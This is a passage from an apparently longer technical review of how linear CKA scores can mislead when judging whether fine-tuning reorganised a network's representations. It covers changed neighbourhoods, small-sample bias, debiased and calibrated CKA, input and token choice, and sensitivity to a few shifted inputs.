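Linear regression predicts the original representation perfectly from the noisy one, because the whole signal is still there. In the other direction, it explains only about k / P of the noisy representation's variance, or 1% in this example. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the reference network's. The same regression would separate the two cases that CKA can't, since it succeeds when fine-tuning has only added something and fails when it has removed something.

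### Changed neighbourhoods

Search systems often return the inputs whose representations are nearest to a query, so a change of neighbours can change their results even if the layer's other structure is preserved. CKA can stay close to 1 even when every input's nearest neighbour changes.

A set of eight reviews contains one for each combination of tone (favourable or unfavourable), topic (food or service) and length (long or short). The baseline encodes tone as ±3 and topic as ±1 and ignores length, so each review's nearest neighbour is the one that differs from it only in length. After fine-tuning, the layer still encodes tone as ±3, but it now encodes length as ±1 and ignores topic. All eight nearest neighbours have changed, because each is now the review that differs only in topic. CKA is still 81/82, or about 0.99, because tone accounts for nine tenths of the variance.

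CKA can also fall while every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all the distances can lower CKA but preserve their order, which determines the neighbours. The four reviews, for example, form a rectangle with sides of 6 and 2. Stretching the short side to 5.8 keeps it shorter than the other, so the distances rank in the same order, but CKA drops to 0.80.

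CKA can fall much further when there are more inputs. Suppose training adds the same constant to every squared distance, which a wide enough layer could do by giving each input a feature of equal strength that no other input has. The order of the distances stays the same, but every possible component of the Gram matrix gains the same amount of variance, so the baseline's few large components stand out less. As the constant grows, CKA approaches √(R / (n − 1)), where R is the baseline's participation ratio and n is the number of inputs. If R is 10 and n is 1,000, the limit is 0.10.

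This value is nearly the same as in the noise example because strong noise in a very large number of dimensions also pushes all the inputs apart by almost equal amounts. In the extreme case, CKA can therefore be 0.1 even when every input keeps all its neighbours in the same order.

Shi and colleagues rank such comparisons by strength. Distances, up to a common scale, determine the order of the distances, and the order determines the neighbours, but neither step works in reverse. CKA depends on the distances up to scale. Shi and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about whether large pretrained models are converging on a common representation partly because some count shared neighbours and others compare all distances. Two researchers could disagree in the same way about whether fine-tuning had reorganised a layer, without either making a mistake. The choice of neighbourhood also affects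 the result. If a researcher always compares the ten nearest neighbours, adding inputs brings the tenth one closer, so the comparison moves to finer distances.

### Changed information or computation

CKA has no fixed relation to the information in a layer, which is what a readout could recover from it, or to the computation, which is what the network does with it. Most readers probably take "reorganisation" to mean a change in one or both of these.

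If the baseline encodes tone as ±3 and topic as ±1, and fine-tuning completely erases topic, CKA is 9/√82, or about 0.994, even though no readout could recover the topic from that layer. If fine-tuning leaves the layer unchanged and retrains only the output layer to reverse the network's classifications, CKA is 1.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* gives a trained example of the converse, a large change in geometry with no change in function. Networks were trained by gradient descent on XOR, where the correct answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Training found six solutions with two neurons each, which fell into two families whose Gram matrices were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then took one solution, added a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, copied that neuron and scaled up both copies. The added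 neurons had no effect on the network's output for any input, but its Gram matrix came to resemble one from the other family. The researchers compared uncentered Gram matrices by correlation instead of using CKA, but adding, copying and rescaling features also lowers CKA.

The paper proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of changes that preserve the function act on the representation only through these three operations. It also proves that, with enough neurons, a network computing any given function can reach a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1 with any reference geometry, provided the inputs are in general position and there are at most d + 1 of them, where d is their dimension. The width that guarantees this grows with the square of the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs it is about half a million neurons more than the function needs, so the theorem doesn't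 show that the geometry of a layer of ordinary size can vary nearly this much while the function stays the same.

Whether two representations hold the same information can also depend on how they are read out. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four neurons that encode a direction. The neurons prefer directions 90 degrees apart, and each is silent for directions 90 degrees or more from its own. If all four preferences turn by 45 degrees, a linear readout can still recover any direction exactly once its weights have adjusted. But when the neurons are tested on north, east, south and west, each direction drives one neuron before the turn and two after it, sharing one with each neighbouring direction. Linear CKA between the two sets of responses is 0.82.

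Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the two codes functionally equivalent for any task that treats all directions alike. However, a linear classifier could separate north and south from east and west before the turn but not after it, because the responses to north and south now add up to the same total as the responses to east and west. A nonlinear classifier would still succeed. The fall to 0.82 therefore reflects no loss for the first kind of task but a real loss for this linear classification, which is why Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth write that such sensitivity may be "either a bug or a feature".

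### Four premises

To get from a low score to the conclusion that fine-tuning has reorganised what a model knows or does, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The fall is larger than measurement error and the ordinary variation between training runs.
2. A few inputs or a few directions in activation space aren't responsible for it.
3. The change in geometry is of the kind claimed, such as features replaced and not merely rescaled.
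4. That change alters the information in the layer or the computation the network performs.

The first two concern whether the score describes the whole layer. Everything so far in this section bears on the third and fourth, because in every constructed case the score was assumed to be exact and still did not determine what kind of change had occurred.

Not every claim needs all four premises. The claim that the distances among these inputs have changed needs only the first, or the first two if it is about inputs in general. A claim that training has replaced old features with new ones needs the third as well. A claim about knowledge or ability needs the fourth. The scheme doesn't cover rotation, which doesn't lower the CKA score, so a high score can't rule it out.

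Published claims tend to have strong evidence for some premises and little for others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* has unusually strong evidence for the first, because it checked its low scores against clean models trained from different seeds. This justifies the claim that relations among the inputs were altered. The paper adds the word "fundamentally", which requires the second and third premises. Accuracy did collapse, but that is separate evidence about what the models could do, and it doesn't show that the change CKA detected caused the collapse.

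*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* relies on the fourth premise when it treats CKA on text tokens as a direct reflection of language understanding. There is some reason to be wary of this, because Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that the layers that changed most in fine-tuning were not the ones with the most components driving task performance.

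### The case for geometry itself

One reply is that the fourth premise is too strong, because the geometry of a representation has consequences of its own. Kornblith and colleagues point to methods for generating and restyling images, which measure the similarity of two images by the distance between their activations in a trained classifier. These methods work, which suggests that the distances are meaningful. In these methods, and in nearest-neighbour search, stretching one feature changes the result even if a linear probe could undo the stretch.

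Their other argument, that gradient descent depends on scale, has a simple form for a new linear readout. Each small step reduces the remaining error along a component by a fraction proportional to that component's variance. In the four-review example, a new readout would learn tone nine times as fast as topic before fine-tuning, and topic nine times as fast as tone afterwards. The layer has lost nothing, but it would respond differently to further training. Adding a dominant feature also slows learning along all the other components, because the largest component limits how big a step gradient descent can safely take.

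This defence is convincing for features that have become stronger or weaker and for large new features added alongside the old ones. It also applies to changed neighbourhoods, although the eight reviews show that CKA can miss those completely. It doesn't apply to rotation, which changes neither distances nor how fast a new readout learns, and it doesn't show that information has been lost or that the network now computes something different.

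Some theoretical work links representational geometry to computation under certain conditions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different geometries, or different functions with the same geometry. But if the network must also withstand random noise in its weights, far fewer representations are possible, and they must be specific to the task.

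*Parameter Symmetries* reaches a similar result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It considers the equivalent versions of a network that have the smallest total squared weights. Under some further conditions, these versions have no idle features, and each remaining feature counts in the Gram matrix according to its contribution to the network's function. A change in the relative strength of features would then mean that the function had changed too. Common training methods favour small weights, so the small-weights condition is plausible. But neither proof covers a network with dozens of layers that was pretrained and then briefly fine-tuned.

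## How the number and choice of inputs move the score

Researchers can only estimate linear CKA from a sample of inputs, and both the size and the contents of the sample affect the score. The score alone is therefore not enough to check the first of the four premises, that a fall is larger than measurement error and ordinary variation between training runs.

### Why few inputs raise the score

Two representations with nothing in common can have a high linear CKA. Suppose each is a table of independent random numbers with n rows, d columns, mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited inputs, the score would be 0. With n inputs, it is about

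d / (n + d)

The cause is the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which holds the dot product of each input with itself. A diagonal entry is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. Any other entry is a sum of d products with random signs, so it averages 0 and has variance d. In the inner product of the two matrices, which is the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products largely cancel and each of the n diagonal products is about d², so the total is about nd². The squared norm of each matrix is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the other entries, or nd(n + d). Dividing the numerator by this gives d / (n + d).

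Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 features. For two random tables of that width, the formula gives a CKA of 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for tables of different widths, 1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)), where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the widths.

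Real layers usually have a smaller bias because they don't spread their variance evenly over all their features. When the variances are uneven, the participation ratio R replaces d in the calculation. A layer with 4,096 features but an R of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance with 1,000 inputs. Width still matters in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares image models on the same 1,024 images, using two families whose members differ only in width. The score a pair could reach by chance rose with their combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

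The bias persists when the representations are related. Let c be the score that unlimited inputs would give, and suppose both versions of a layer have participation ratio R. The diagonals add the same amount to the numerator as before, and the measured score is about

(nc + R) / (n + R)

This is a weighted average of the true score and 1.

| Score with unlimited inputs | R = 4,096, 1,000 inputs | R = 4,096, 10,000 inputs | R = 50, 1,000 inputs |
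|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measured fall from 1 is the true fall multiplied by n / (n + R), so in the first of these settings a true fall of 0.4 is measured as 0.08. Because this bias makes a changed layer look stable, it mostly leads to understated claims of reorganisation. It is a bigger problem for claims that a layer has hardly changed.

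This upward bias also distorts comparisons. Suppose two layers of the same model both have a true score of 0.6, but the variance is spread over about 10 components in one (R = 10) and 1,000 in the other (R = 1,000). With 1,000 inputs, they score 0.60 and 0.80. A plot of scores by depth would show much more change in the layer with the lower R, even though the true scores are equal. The same problem affects comparisons between models of different widths and between studies with different numbers of inputs. Keeping the chance score below 0.05 takes about 19 times as many inputs as R.

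### Debiased CKA

Since the bias comes from the diagonals, the usual correction discards them. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentered Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. An unbiased estimate of HSIC, the unnormalised quantity behind CKA, is

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + S(K̃) S(L̃) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 S(K̃L̃) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where S adds up all the entries of a matrix. The second and third terms do the centering without the diagonal. Debiased CKA is HSICᵤ(K, L) divided by the square root of HSICᵤ(K, K) × HSICᵤ(L, L).

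Debiased CKA estimates the score that unlimited inputs would give, and it can be negative. The four restaurant reviews have a standard score of 0.22 and a debiased score of −0.32, but four inputs are far too few for a stable estimate. Even with many inputs, a small bias remains because, as Chun and colleagues explain, a ratio of unbiased estimates isn't unbiased.

The two versions of CKA can also differ on whether a layer has changed. In one of the earlier constructed cases, training gave every input a feature of equal strength that no other input had, and standard CKA fell towards 0.10. Those features change only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, so debiased CKA stays at exactly 1. Standard CKA usually hides change, but it fell here because only the trained version of the layer gained many dimensions. A standard score much lower than the debiased one suggests this kind of change, specific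 to individual inputs.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) first tested standard and debiased CKA on random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with tables that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. The standard score rose steeply with the number of columns; the formula for different widths gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

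They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. The fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, covered 720 images, and the MEG recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, covered 1,854. Brain recordings often have few inputs and many features, and the number of features varies by region. The primary visual cortex had about 1,000 measurement points per person, compared with about 110 for a face-selective region in the left hemisphere.

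As a control, Murphy and colleagues shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images. With fMRI, standard CKA was only slightly higher for the matched data than for the shuffled data, and with MEG the two did not differ. Debiased CKA was small but positive for matched fMRI data, and zero for matched MEG data and for shuffled data. Only the debiased version reproduced the established finding that early visual regions resemble the early layers of a classifier and later regions resemble the later layers. Without this control, a researcher could have taken the standard scores as evidence that the classifiers and the brain represented the images similarly.

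Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain data. An exact formula makes this more specific. Averaging a centered Gram matrix over every possible shuffle makes all its diagonal entries equal and all its other entries equal. The average CKA over all shuffles then works out as

√(R₁R₂) / (n − 1)

where R₁ and R₂ are the participation ratios measured on the same n inputs. The shuffled score therefore depends only on the number of inputs and on how widely each representation spreads its variance. Any researcher can calculate it without shuffling anything. It also gives a quick check on published results. In the study of robot-control models that reported 0.79 for matched rows and 0.02 for shuffled ones, few-input bias can have contributed very little to the 0.79.

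### Recording only some of the neurons

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of neurons, which biases the score downwards. Chun and colleagues found that, if all neurons have the same variance, the debiased score is on average about

c / √((1 + (R₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (R₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where c is the true score and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of neurons recorded. Two populations that match perfectly and have 300 equally strong dimensions would score about 0.40 if the researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. The proportional loss is the same whether the true score is high or low. It explains why debiased CKA was right about random numbers, whose true score is 0, and can still be wrong about real recordings.

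Chun and colleagues checked this with recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, using about 1,000 electrodes in each. They split the electrodes from one region in one monkey into two separate groups, so the true score was 1 on average. The standard and debiased scores were well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes. A new estimator that corrects for the limited sampling of both inputs and neurons stayed close to 1. Comparing the two monkeys with this estimator gave scores of about 0.6 for the primary visual cortex, 0.45 for an intermediate region and 0.3 for a late one.

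Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the loss to the principal components. With few neurons, the smaller components mix with one another and no longer point in the same directions as in the full population. In a test with 20 of 103 recorded neurons from another visual region, their estimate of the whole population's similarity to computer models was consistently higher than the measured CKA. They also constructed an example, using a variant of CCA, in which recording fewer neurons reversed the ranking of two models, because the better model matched the brain along smaller components, which the sampling distorted more.

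A researcher who studies a fine-tuned model can record every feature, so this bias shouldn't arise. It can return if the researcher saves memory by keeping a random subset of features or by projecting them onto fewer random directions. Using the same subset for both versions at least keeps an unchanged layer's score at 1. With separate random subsets of 512 features, an unchanged layer with an R of 100 would score only about 0.84, and the drop would look like an effect of training.

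### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction that works for any similarity measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of one representation, recalculates the score and repeats this at least 200 times. The 95th percentile of these scores and the original one becomes the threshold τ. If the measured score is s, the calibrated score is

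(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A measured score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.80, for example, becomes 0.60. This is the true value from the table above, because in that simple setting calibration reverses the weighted average almost exactly. The paper's experiments confirm that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA on random data with or without a shared signal.

Calibration can also correct for a bias that debiased CKA misses. When researchers compare two models, they often calculate a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Deeper models have more pairs, so their highest score is greater even if all the layers are unrelated. In simulations with layers of pure noise, the highest score rose steadily as the number of layers per model went from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair separately didn't remove this bias. The researcher has to apply each shuffle to all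 the layers of one model, record the highest score, and calibrate the observed highest score against the distribution of those from the shuffles.

These corrections weakened the CKA evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. The study reexamined 204 pairs of vision and language models using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For debiased CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, probably because debiasing had already corrected for width but not for the choice of the best pair of layers. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

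The paper concludes that the apparent convergence in global geometry largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. All 204 pairs remained more similar than expected by chance, so the models have something in common. But most of the apparent increase in similarity with capability came from wider layers and from having more layers to choose from.

Choosing among layers causes the opposite problem in studies of fine-tuning, because the layer with the lowest score tends to get the most attention. The lowest of 40 layer scores will be lower than a typical one even if training affected every layer equally. A fair test would compare it with the lowest of 40 layer scores from a control run.

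### What to compare a fall with

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all. A fine-tuned model is almost always related to its baseline, because fine-tuning starts from the baseline's weights. Suppose a layer scores 0.6 after fine-tuning and the highest score in 500 shuffles is 0.05. The p-value is 1/501, which is highly significant, but it only shows that the layer still has something in common with the same layer in the baseline. It doesn't show whether the fall from 1 to 0.6 is unusual.

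To judge the fall in CKA, the researcher needs a null distribution of scores from training runs that differ in some harmless way, such as the random seed. This distribution shows how often harmless variation produces a score as low as the one observed. The study of noisy training data came close to this by comparing seeds. Comparing its low scores with scores from shuffled inputs would have been far less informative. The split-electrode test on monkeys is similar in that it measures the score to expect when the true value is 1.

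What counts as harmless variation depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a pretrained model on reviews with five different seeds. Every run scores about 0.6 against the pretrained model, and the runs score about 0.9 against each other. The drop from 1 to about 0.6 is repeatable and larger than the differences between seeds, but any further training of the same length might have had a similar effect. To attribute the drop to the reviews, the researcher would also have to train the pretrained model on ordinary text for the same number of steps and with the same learning rate. If that control scored 0.65 against the pretrained model, further training in general would explain most of the drop.

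Fine-tuned models can have higher CKA scores with each other than with the baseline they started from if they all move in the same direction, and lower scores if each moves in its own direction.

Retraining takes far more compute than shuffling, which takes almost none. With K control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (K + 1), so reaching the conventional 0.05 requires 19 runs, which is often impractical for a large language model. Three or four control runs can still show the typical size of the variation, and a formal test isn't needed for a gap as wide as the one in the study of noisy data, where clean models scored 0.890 and noise-trained ones 0.42. A score of 0.94 is harder to interpret without any control runs, because harmless variation could easily lower the score that much.

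### The same models on different inputs

The score depends on which inputs the researcher chose, even after debiasing or calibration. Suppose there are thousands of restaurant reviews instead of four, all at the same four positions, and half of them are about the food. As before, fine-tuning changes tone from ±3 to ±1 and topic from ±1 to ±3. Only the share of favourable reviews varies.

| Share of favourable reviews | Linear CKA |
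|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1 |

Every row compares the same two versions of the model. As the reviews become more uniform in tone, tone accounts for less of the variance and the score depends more on topic. When every review is favourable, only topic varies, and CKA is 1 because strengthening the only feature that varies does not lower the score. Online reviews are often mostly favourable, so a researcher who samples them at random could get a much higher score than one who balances favourable and unfavourable reviews.

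#### Categories

A mixture of very different inputs can hide disagreement in a similar way. Imagine images from ten equally common and equally distinct categories. In each of two models, half of the variance lies between categories, over nine components, and half lies within them, spread evenly over 100. The models agree completely about the categories and not at all about the individual images within each one. Their CKA, even with unlimited inputs, is

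(0.5² / 9) / (0.5² / 9 + 0.5² / 100) = 0.92

The categories dominate the score because they concentrate their half of the variance in fewer components. Using images from a single category would lower the score to 0.

Re-Align (2026), a workshop on comparing representations, held a competition that exploited this effect. In one track, entrants looked for the 20 vision models with the most similar representations, and in the other they looked for 1,000 images on which the models differed most, with CKA as the measure. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a report on the image track, explains that choosing strange and varied images is the wrong strategy. The roughly 141 models were all competent classifiers, so they agreed on broad distinctions such as dogs versus cars. Centering doesn't remove those distinctions, which then account for most of the variance.

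*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which presents winning entries in both tracks, used only pictures of dog breeds to expose differences between models. In the other track, the most similar models were the ones with the lowest capacity. The paper's explanation is that small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations, so they share little beyond what the task requires. This is plausible, but the ranking alone doesn't establish it. The upward bias from using few inputs probably isn't the explanation, because it raises scores more for wide layers, and small models usually have narrow ones.

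In fine-tuning studies, a high CKA score on varied inputs may only mean that the model still separates broad categories. For example, fine-tuning on dog breeds could completely rearrange the representations of the breeds without much effect on a score computed from dogs, cars and furniture. Using only dog images would reveal the change, but would exaggerate it if the claim were about images in general.

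#### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two layers can also have similar geometry because both preserve the similarities among the inputs. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, almost any network will give them similar activations in its early layers, whether or not it has learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that the similarity matrices of different networks correlate strongly with the similarities among the inputs, especially in shallow layers. They treat the input similarities as a confounder and use regression to remove the part of each layer's similarity matrix that these predict, then compare what is left. On image and language data, the corrected measures distinguished networks with similar learned features from random networks in cases where the ordinary measures failed.

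Shuffling can't detect this problem because it breaks the link between matching inputs, which removes the effect of shared input similarity from the null distribution but leaves it in the measured score. Early layers often score near 1 after fine-tuning, as they did in the study of semantic roles, and some of that stability may come from the text. If a layer preserves the geometry of its inputs both before and after training, a high score is accurate, since the layer's geometry hasn't changed. But the score is then weak evidence that the layer has kept what it learned in pretraining, because an untrained layer might score nearly as high. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the score could come from the inputs.

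#### Features that coincide

Fine-tuning could also replace one feature with another that happens to match it on the test inputs. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this problem for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in two systems. Kang and colleagues note that RSA with an added centering step is equivalent to CKA, so CKA should have the same problem.

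Researchers trained one copy of an image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second copy relied on that pixel so heavily that it did no better than chance on ordinary photographs. When the researchers arranged the pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the first network's distances between categories, the two networks could have a high representational similarity analysis (RSA) score despite using entirely different features. In a simpler example, the score between two fixed mathematical functions was high for one set of input points and low for another.

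A language model could similarly switch from judging the tone of a review to looking for a star rating in the text. If every favourable test review mentions five stars and every unfavourable one mentions one star, the switch might not lower CKA. To detect the switch, the researcher needs reviews in which tone and rating conflict.

#### How far scores carry over

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) measured how much the choice of dataset matters by calculating linear CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset often weren't on another. Models trained on images alone, without labels, gave the most consistent results, while architecture and size made little difference to consistency.

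Ciernik and colleagues found that scores varied least between datasets for pairs of models with very high or very low average scores, and most for pairs in the middle. A score of 0.6 from one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the score on another. The models they compared were trained separately, so a fine-tuned model and its baseline may behave more consistently. They also found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. But how the models would compare on another kind of image can't be inferred from a larger sample of the same kind.

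### Which tokens count as inputs

With language models, a researcher must also choose whether to average a text's activations over its tokens, use only the last token's activations, or give each token its own row. These options produce different matrices from the same texts and can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose each token's activations contain two components. The review component, such as overall tone, has variance 1 and is the same for every token in a review. The token component has variance 4 and varies independently from token to token. Fine-tuning keeps the review component and replaces the token component with an unrelated one. With one row per token, CKA is 1/17, or about 0.06. Averaging each review's activations over 100 tokens reduces the variance of the token component from 4 to 0.04, so CKA rises to 0.998. If fine-tuning had replaced the review component instead, CKA would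 have been 0.94 with one row per token and 0.002 after averaging.

Neighbouring tokens in real text aren't independent, so the contrast would usually be less extreme, but averaging still gives more weight to whatever a text's tokens have in common. The high scores in most layers of the largest OLMo2 model came from averaged tokens, so individual tokens may have changed more than those scores suggest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also averages over tokens for its language models, so its findings about convergence apply to whole captions, not to the words in them.

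Using the last token avoids averaging. In models such as GPT-2, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the only one that can reflect the entire text. However, its activations also depend on which token it is. If some reviews end in a full stop and others in an exclamation mark, the punctuation can split them into two categories, with the same effect on the score as the split between dogs and cars.

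Giving each token its own row doesn't fully solve a shortage of inputs, because tokens from the same review resemble each other in both versions of the model, much as an input resembles itself. Debiased CKA removes only the comparison of each token with itself, so comparisons between different tokens of the same review still bias the score upward. Adding more reviews reduces this bias. But for features that all the tokens in a review share, adding more tokens per review doesn't reduce it, so 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens make 100,000 rows with about as much bias as 1,000 inputs.

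The dependence between tokens from the same text also affects calibration. Shuffling tokens freely would separate tokens that belong together and make the chance scores too low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles that keep these groups together. For reviews of equal length, a researcher can swap whole reviews and keep the tokens within each one in order.

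Once the activations are available, it takes little extra computation to calculate the score both on individual tokens and on the average over each text's tokens. If only the token score falls, the change is mostly in how the model represents individual words in context, whereas a fall in only the average score means the change is in what the words of a text share, such as its topic or tone.

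## How a few data points or directions can control the score

Because of how linear CKA weights variance, a single direction in activation space or a few inputs that lie far from the rest can lower the score. The second of the four premises is that neither has done so, and debiasing the score or adding more inputs doesn't make that premise true.

### Variance counts twice

CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their variances, so a component that both representations share counts in proportion to the square of its variance. If one component accounts for half of a layer's variance and 100 equal components share the rest, the large one has 99% of the weight.

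A large component can reflect a single input rather than anything most inputs share. An input far enough from the others creates its own component, on which it has an extreme value and the other inputs are near zero.

### Moving part of the data

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the inputs move as a block. Take a centered representation, leave a subset S of the inputs in place and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. They call this a subset translation. As c grows, the linear CKA between the old and new representations approaches

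ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / mean ‖x‖² × √R

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, the subset whose representations do not move. The middle factor is the squared length of S's average position divided by the average squared length over all inputs. R is the participation ratio of the original representation. The formula does not include the direction of movement.

Their proof expands every dot product and keeps the highest powers of c. A shorter proof uses the principal-component formula. When c is very large, nearly all the variance in the new representation lies along the direction of movement, so the representation effectively has one component. Each input has one of two positions on this component, depending on whether it moved. After centering and scaling to length 1, the position is −√((1 − ρ) / (ρn)) for the inputs in S and √(ρ / ((1 − ρ)n)) for the others, where n is the number of inputs.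 These positions form the vector v.

With one component on the new side, CKA reduces to Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ · v)² / √Σᵢ λᵢ². The numerator equals ‖Xᵀv‖². Because X is centered, the average position of the inputs that moved was originally −ρ / (1 − ρ) times the average of S, and substituting this gives

‖Xᵀv‖² = n × ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖²

By the definition of the participation ratio, the denominator is n × mean ‖x‖² / √R. Dividing one by the other gives the theorem.

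The product of the theorem's first two factors, b, is the share of the original variance that lies between the average positions of the two groups. The limit is b√R, and it is the same whichever group moves, because centering removes any shift that all the inputs share.

Suppose half the inputs move, so that ρ / (1 − ρ) is 1. If the ratio of squared lengths is 0.1 and R is 9, CKA approaches 0.1 × √9 = 0.3. If only one input out of 10,000 moves, S can be that single input, because moving it away from the others is equivalent to moving the others away from it. Then ρ is 1/10,000. If the input started at a typical distance from the centre, the ratio of squared lengths is 1, and with an R of 25 the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have kept all their distances from one another.

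Fine-tuning a classifier may have nearly the same effect as moving half the inputs. For example, a model that learns to judge sentiment pushes favourable reviews away from unfavourable ones. If tone accounted for 1% of the variance in the pretrained layer and R was 25, CKA approaches 0.05 as the two groups move apart, even if training only strengthens this existing feature and the reviews within each group don't move relative to each other.

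The study of noisy training data gives a hint about whether such a direction explains real low scores. In Qwen2's final layer, CKA was 0.612 on the reviews that the clean and noise-trained models classified alike. If the predicted class had dominated that layer in both models, CKA on those reviews should have been close to 1, provided both classes were well represented among them. So either the noise-trained model had no such dominant direction, or the two models also differed in other ways.

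### How far the inputs have to move

The theorem describes a limit, and its practical importance depends on how quickly the score approaches it. There is an exact formula if the inputs move in a direction that the baseline doesn't use. Let d be the distance they move, divided by the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an input from the centre, and let q be the limit from the theorem. The movement adds a multiple of vvᵀ to the Gram matrix, and the size of that addition relative to the original matrix is t = ρ(1 − ρ)√R d². Then

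CKA = (1 + qt) / √(1 + 2qt + t²)

| Distance moved (d) | Half the inputs move, R = 9 | One input in 10,000 moves, R = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A large group of inputs can lower CKA by moving only a short distance, but a single input has to move about 59 times the typical distance to bring it down to 0.5. The required distance is proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so it falls to about 19 times the typical distance when there are only 1,000 inputs.

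Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from an identical cube beside it. They then moved the second cube's points together in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and shifted sets of points quickly fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube kept their relative positions and the two cubes remained separate.

The theorem explains this result. Only about 0.36% of the original variance lay between the two cubes and R was about 987, which gives a limit of 0.11 for CKA. By the formula above, a shift of only about 11 lowers CKA to 0.2, and this is less than the typical distance between two random points in the same cube, which is about 13.

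CKA also fell below 0.2 with a nonlinear kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance. It stayed high only when the kernel was so narrow that it compared just the closest points. That setting was much less informative in the original tests by Kornblith and colleagues.

For a more realistic test, Davari and colleagues used a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output, with about 91% accuracy. Then they shifted the activations of all images in one class in a direction that took none of them across the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to about 0, but one linear classifier still scored above 90% on both. The shift would also have no effect on the next layer of a network if that layer's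 weights were orthogonal to it.

How far the score falls depends on the original features. If ten equally common and equally distinct classes account for all the variance, moving one of them lowers CKA only to 0.33. A fall to about 0 implies that the difference between the moved class and the rest originally made up very little of the variance in this network.

Davari and colleagues also moved single images. The score again fell to low values, but only at much greater distances. They acknowledge that these distances are relatively large, but argue that one point in tens of thousands shouldn't have so much influence on a measure of similarity.

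In another experiment, they multiplied the artificial points by random invertible matrices. Inverting the matrix recovers the original points exactly, but CKA fell to about 0 even when the matrix entries had a small mean and a small spread. The cause is probably again a dominant direction, because a large matrix whose entries have a nonzero mean stretches one direction far more than the others.

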